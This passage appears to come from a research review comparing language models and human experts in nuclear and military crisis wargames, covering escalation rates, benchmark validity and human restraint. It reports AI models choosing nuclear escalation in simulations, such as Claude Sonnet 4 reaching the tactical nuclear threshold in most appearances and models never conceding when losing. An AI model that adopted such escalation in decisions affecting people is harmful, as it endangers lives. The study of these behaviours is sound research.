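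Claude Sonnet 4's results show the risk of predicting a model's behavior from a test that matches the situation less closely. In Payne's crisis questions in English, it chose the riskiest option at most once in about 150 answers. In his tournament, it reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 12 of 14 appearances. The tournament let it escalate gradually against an opponent that was doing the same, and nothing in its one-shot answers indicated how far it would go.

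Rates for single answers are also hard to compare with rates for games, because a game contains many decisions. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its benchmark answers. But if two players each had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one would do so in 55% of 20-turn games. This calculation treats each decision as independent, but a crisis that is dangerous on turn 9 will probably still be dangerous on turn 10, so measuring the rate for games requires running them.

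Studies outside military crises have found similar limits. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a ranking based on models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted 94% of their other such choices, but there was a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 standard tests of preferences with play in three games about shared resources. The test results did not consistently predict play, but a description of a model fitted to its play in one game helped to predict its choices in the others. A model's play in one crisis game may likewise predict its play in another better than any questionnaire does.

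A single decision also can't show how often a player would reach that position. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game, a successful nuclear launch ends the match, and the opponent gets no warning. Launches decided 46 of 54 matches, and in each of those 46 only the winner launched. A test of the last turn alone would show that players launch when they can, but it would miss how they compete to be able to launch first.

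Touchent's models never had to choose whether to arm, because Alpha had already armed its weapons in round 9, even in the version where it was winning easily. That history may also have made a launch seem like the expected next step, as the previous player's reasons did in *Civilization V*. If the models played the first nine rounds themselves, those that refused to launch might never arm, and some of those that always launched might not either.

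## Human players in the same or similar crises

Another way to separate the effect of the scenario from that of the player is to give people the same scenario. Suppose we give fifty army officers the briefing for Arden's president, without filling in what it leaves out, and run a model on the same text fifty times. If the officers order far fewer strikes than the model, the scenario can't be the whole explanation. If they order about as many, the scenario may be enough to explain the strikes, though the officers and the model could have different reasons.

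No published study appears to have tested people and language models in the same nuclear crisis. The studies that compare them directly use crises without nuclear options, and the figures on human players' use of nuclear weapons come from other games.

### The same crisis for experts and models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis to teams of national security experts and to OpenAI models that are now far out of date. The conference version of the paper compares 107 experts in 21 teams with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The enlarged version adds GPT-4o and 107 more experts, for a total of 214 experts in 48 teams.

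The players acted as deputies to senior American officials, advising the president on the coming week. Chinese militia boats were crowding a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and had fired on a helicopter. The group's commander wanted to switch on a new defence system that could choose targets and fire by itself. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

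In the first move, teams chose from seven options, which included holding fire at all costs, letting the system fire automatically, and shooting at nearby Chinese vessels. Whatever they advised, the president switched the system on, and it killed Chinese fishermen serving in the militia. In the second move, teams chose how to respond, with options ranging from diplomacy to an attack. Neither list included nuclear weapons, and the game ended before the players learned the results of their second response.

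In each simulated game, a single model wrote a discussion among six imaginary experts and then gave their choices. Each model played 80 games under each set of instructions. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the human teams on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. These results don't establish that the models and humans agreed on those actions, because 48 human teams are too few to reveal small differences.

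Only some of the remaining differences pointed toward escalation. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the system pick targets while a human decided whether to shoot. After the deaths, all three models were more likely than the experts to increase weapons production. In the conference version, Lamparth and colleagues had concluded that the models were more ready than people to escalate in the first move. With twice as many experts, they concluded that the models might escalate by using the new weapon but also avoided shooting first.

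Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the study's authors, told Politico that in her team's wargames "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," an American general known for his aggressive stance in the Cold War, as The Decoder reports. The comparison with experts only partly supports this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they gave a team's decision without writing a discussion first. Writing the discussion brought them closer to the experts' level and took GPT-4o above it.

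The measure of aggressiveness is also rough. It counts 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence, and only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalation. A team that selects more options therefore often looks more aggressive, and longer discussions led the models to select more options. By the same measure, human teams that had chosen restraint in the first move were aggressive in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73% to 86% for the models.

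Lamparth and colleagues also removed the president's priorities from the models' briefing. The third priority was to avoid escalation, yet the models used more force with the list than without it. With the list, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, and GPT-4 was 24 points less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. The models may have put more weight on protecting sailors and ships, which came first on the list. This fits League and Dawson's suggestion that an assigned objective raises escalation. But the list made no significant difference in the second move. The experts always had the list, so it is unclear whether removing it would have changed their choices in the same way.

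Lamparth and colleagues told the models to behave as humans would, as accurately as possible, which makes it hard to attribute any of these results to the models' own dispositions. A model that fires on the boats may be predicting what American officials would do. However, the models were poor at imitating particular people. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the choices, and the simulated experts hardly ever disagreed with one another.

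### Comparisons from 2026

Solopova and colleagues, whose crisis exercises also lacked a nuclear option, compared six newer models with groups of students who had done the same exercises. In the first round, the models' choices matched the students' in 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of cases. In the second round, the range fell to 16% to 33%. Both the students and the models made more severe choices in the second round, so the comparison is not evidence that the rise is peculiar to models.

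The matches are hard to interpret because each country apparently had only one group of students. A second group might have disagreed with the first just as often. The students had also discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, whereas the models wrote both rounds in one reply. This difference alone could explain why agreement fell.

In Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which played the part of Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The model's instructions included an escalation penalty that averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Designers of other simulations often omit these consequences.

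Over five turns, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block a Norwegian boarding party, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged media footage. It never made a nuclear threat, and it kept the conflict below open war. Specialists on Russia who reviewed the game thought the model's play was more restrained than the real Kremlin's would be. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty and partly to training that favours reasonable-sounding, consensus answers, which is the opposite of the bias that Panda and Reddie suspect. The instructions also gave Russia no clear end goal. No run removed the penalty or added a goal, so the exercise can't show which of these factors explains the restraint.

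### How often people use nuclear weapons

Four sets of human games provide most of the evidence on nuclear use.

| Games | Players | Nuclear use | What followed it | Did looming defeat encourage it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 American crisis games, 1958–72 | Senior officials and officers | Rare | Some games of this kind stopped there | Records too brief to tell |
| *Proud Prophet*, 1983 | American military and political players | Yes | The game ended | One game can't show this |
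| SIGNAL, 425 online games | Mostly volunteers and paid participants | 73% of games | Play continued, up to the fifth and last round | Not tested |
| 15 games on a war over Taiwan | American national security professionals | By the Chinese side in 7 games | Play continued | Yes |

The Cold War records show the most restraint. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, found that officials held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports Pauly's finding that players mentioned retaliation in 12 games, a lack of military usefulness in 9, reputation in 8, ethics in 3 and the precedent set by decades of non-use in 1.

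The officials talked mainly about consequences and rarely about morality, like the models in *Civilization V*, which almost never mentioned ethics unless it was in the prompt. But the consequences the officials thought of made them hold back. The designers of one game, DETEX, had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, yet the American players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. Evidently, a scenario that favours nuclear use does not lead every kind of player to use nuclear weapons.

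Ludvik warns against drawing strong conclusions from the 26 games. Pauly's appendix describes most of the games' scenarios in only a few words, such as "Poland crisis", and in some scenarios nuclear weapons may never have been a serious option. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable.

Nuclear use was far more common in SIGNAL, an online game in which three players each lead an invented country and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used it in *Evidence of the unthinkable* to test whether adding smaller nuclear weapons to an arsenal makes nuclear use more likely. Players scored points for building infrastructure, gathering resources and keeping their territory. A large warhead permanently destroyed six spaces on the map, but deaths did not affect the score.

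Reddie and Goldblum publish regression coefficients, from which we can calculate how often players used nuclear weapons. In the 209 games with only large warheads, the log-odds of nuclear use were 0.981, or odds of 2.67 to 1, which works out to 152 games. The same calculation gives 158 of the 216 games that also had smaller weapons. Players therefore used nuclear weapons in 310 of 425 games, or 73%, and having smaller weapons made almost no difference to how often they did so.

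The players knew there would be five rounds, so some might have saved a nuclear strike for the end. Before the last round, players had used nuclear weapons in 269 games, or 63%. In the last round, they used them in 41 of the 156 games that had stayed non-nuclear until then (26%). The average for the earlier rounds was about 22% per round, assuming every game lasted all five. Knowing when the game would end seems to have had only a small effect, although players may also have struck early because they expected a strike at the end.

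Of the four sets, SIGNAL is the most like Payne's tournament because it has invented countries, a score based partly on territory and no political aftermath. Payne's figure of 95% could be as low as 81% if threats are excluded, and 21 games are too few to distinguish that from SIGNAL's 73%. The two games differ in many ways, so the similar rates could be a coincidence. But people playing for points in a sparse scenario also used nuclear weapons in most games, so a high rate alone doesn't show that language models are unusually prone to escalate.

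SIGNAL's players did not necessarily become more restrained after a nuclear strike either. In a preliminary analysis, *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) reports that games that began with nuclear use tended to have more of it, while games that began peacefully tended to stay peaceful. But the aftermath in SIGNAL consists of lost spaces and points, and players might react differently to a description of the dead.

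Reddie and Goldblum also put similar crises to 208 people in a survey. About 33% of respondents included nuclear use among their recommendations when only large warheads were available, and 64% did when smaller weapons were available too. Fewer than one in six ranked nuclear use first in either case. The list of options can therefore affect people's answers as well as models'. But the smaller weapons hardly mattered in the game, so the survey would have given a misleading picture of how people played it.

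### Defeat in the Taiwan games

*Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, provides the clearest evidence on how the prospect of defeat affects escalation. They ran 15 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and defeat might threaten Communist Party rule.

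*What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) describes how China teams reached that point. They usually landed successfully, then lost ships and ran short of supplies. By the third to fifth week, without a working port or airfield, they had to choose between a bad settlement, probable defeat and nuclear weapons. Cancian calls the last option gambling for resurrection. The payoff model predicts this choice for a losing player, and GPT-5.2 did much the same in Payne's deadline games.

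The China teams that used nuclear weapons knew the United States could do catastrophic damage in return. It made no difference to them whether the United States had 300 warheads or 1,000. They reasoned that a strategic attack on China was unlikely as long as China could still strike back. Since they had already considered retaliation, telling them about it would probably not have stopped them.

Other human teams accepted failure. Chinese forces retreated from Taiwan in five of the 15 games, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and some games ended in a ceasefire without nuclear use. Payne's models never chose a concession, even when they were losing. Human players may be more willing than the models to accept failure, but the two games offered different choices, so this possibility is worth testing directly.

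Cancian writes that most earlier wargames either stopped at nuclear use or scripted it. In two exercises by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the designers had China launch a nuclear strike at the end of the first move and let the players respond for two or three turns. The exercises could show how people act after a nuclear strike but not whether they would have started one (CNAS 2024). In the Taiwan games, players decided both whether to use nuclear weapons first and how to respond if the other side did. Three of these games ended in a nuclear holocaust, which surprised both the designers and the players.

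Cancian warns that the frequency of nuclear use in these games does not measure how likely it is in a real war. The designers cast the players as military commanders and played down politics. Real political leaders might fear escalation and moral condemnation more than the players did. Some players still mentioned that breaking the nuclear taboo would damage their country's reputation.

### What people add to a briefing

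Besides their peers' opinion, people consider other drawbacks of escalating that the scenario doesn't state. Emery (2021) recounts in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* that many of the strategists who played RAND's games in the 1950s had fled from the Second World War or lived through its horrors, so they didn't need the scenario to describe burned cities. Officials also belong to professions with views on what a responsible person does.

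In support of this, Pauly found that American officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. The undergraduates presumably knew what nuclear weapons do, but they had no careers in government to protect.

In SIGNAL, by contrast, experience in national security work had no significant effect on whether a game went nuclear, possibly because its players played in a web browser with no superior watching. If so, the officials' caution depended on their audience as well as their expertise. The evidence for this is thin because the games also differ in almost every other way.

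If officials held back in the Arden game while a model struck, the difference could be because the model cares less about the villagers or because the officials were protecting their reputations.

Researchers could test whether officials strike less often than the model because colleagues are watching. Some officials would play anonymously from home and others in front of their colleagues. If the anonymous officials struck about as often as the model, the audience would explain most of the difference. If they still held back, the model would probably be giving less weight than they do to something in the crisis itself. The officials and the model could also play with and without a description of the villagers' deaths. If the description changed the model's choices but not the officials', the officials had probably already taken the deaths into account.

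People also know they are playing a game, and may take risks they would avoid in a real crisis. Some players have still found the games realistic. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in Thomas Schelling's wargames, said during the Cuban missile crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are".

The format of human games can raise or lower escalation rates. These games favour action over waiting, and League and Dawson note that players' physical and mental states vary from day to day. Human teams also argue before deciding, while a model in Payne's tournament decides alone. Any of these could cause a difference between human and model rates, so a fair comparison would give both the same opponent, number of turns and chance to deliberate.

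### What model-played games can tell us about people

Panda and Reddie think a game played entirely by models is not really a wargame. They define wargaming as "a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions", and call it a category error to treat wargaming as a search for the best strategy. Human players bring institutional knowledge, beliefs they might never state in an interview, and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers and cultures. They think games between models lack all of this, so we can learn about models from them but not about how people would behave in a nuclear war.

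League and Dawson agree that such games reveal much more about models than about how humans would fight. But they would change "human cognition" in the definition to "decision-maker cognition", because they expect people and AI systems to make future decisions together. They also want to compare models with human players to learn whether the two play alike, rather than to prove that the models' moves are correct. They think models should be held to the standard of human play, with all its quirks, rather than perfection.

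The disagreement is therefore mostly about what researchers should study. The results of Lamparth and colleagues support the point both sides share, because simulated teams that behave alike whether their members are pacifists or sociopaths can't represent the variety of people in a real cabinet. Newer models may imitate individuals better, but researchers would have to show that before using a model's escalation rate to predict a government's.

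Wolfe's exercise illustrates the mixed decisions that League and Dawson want to study. When the model answered a NATO move with a protest to the United Nations and staged footage, some attachés wanted to keep pushing, while others urged restraint because they feared public opinion would turn against them. The model's moves affected how far people were willing to go, an effect that a tournament between models can't measure.
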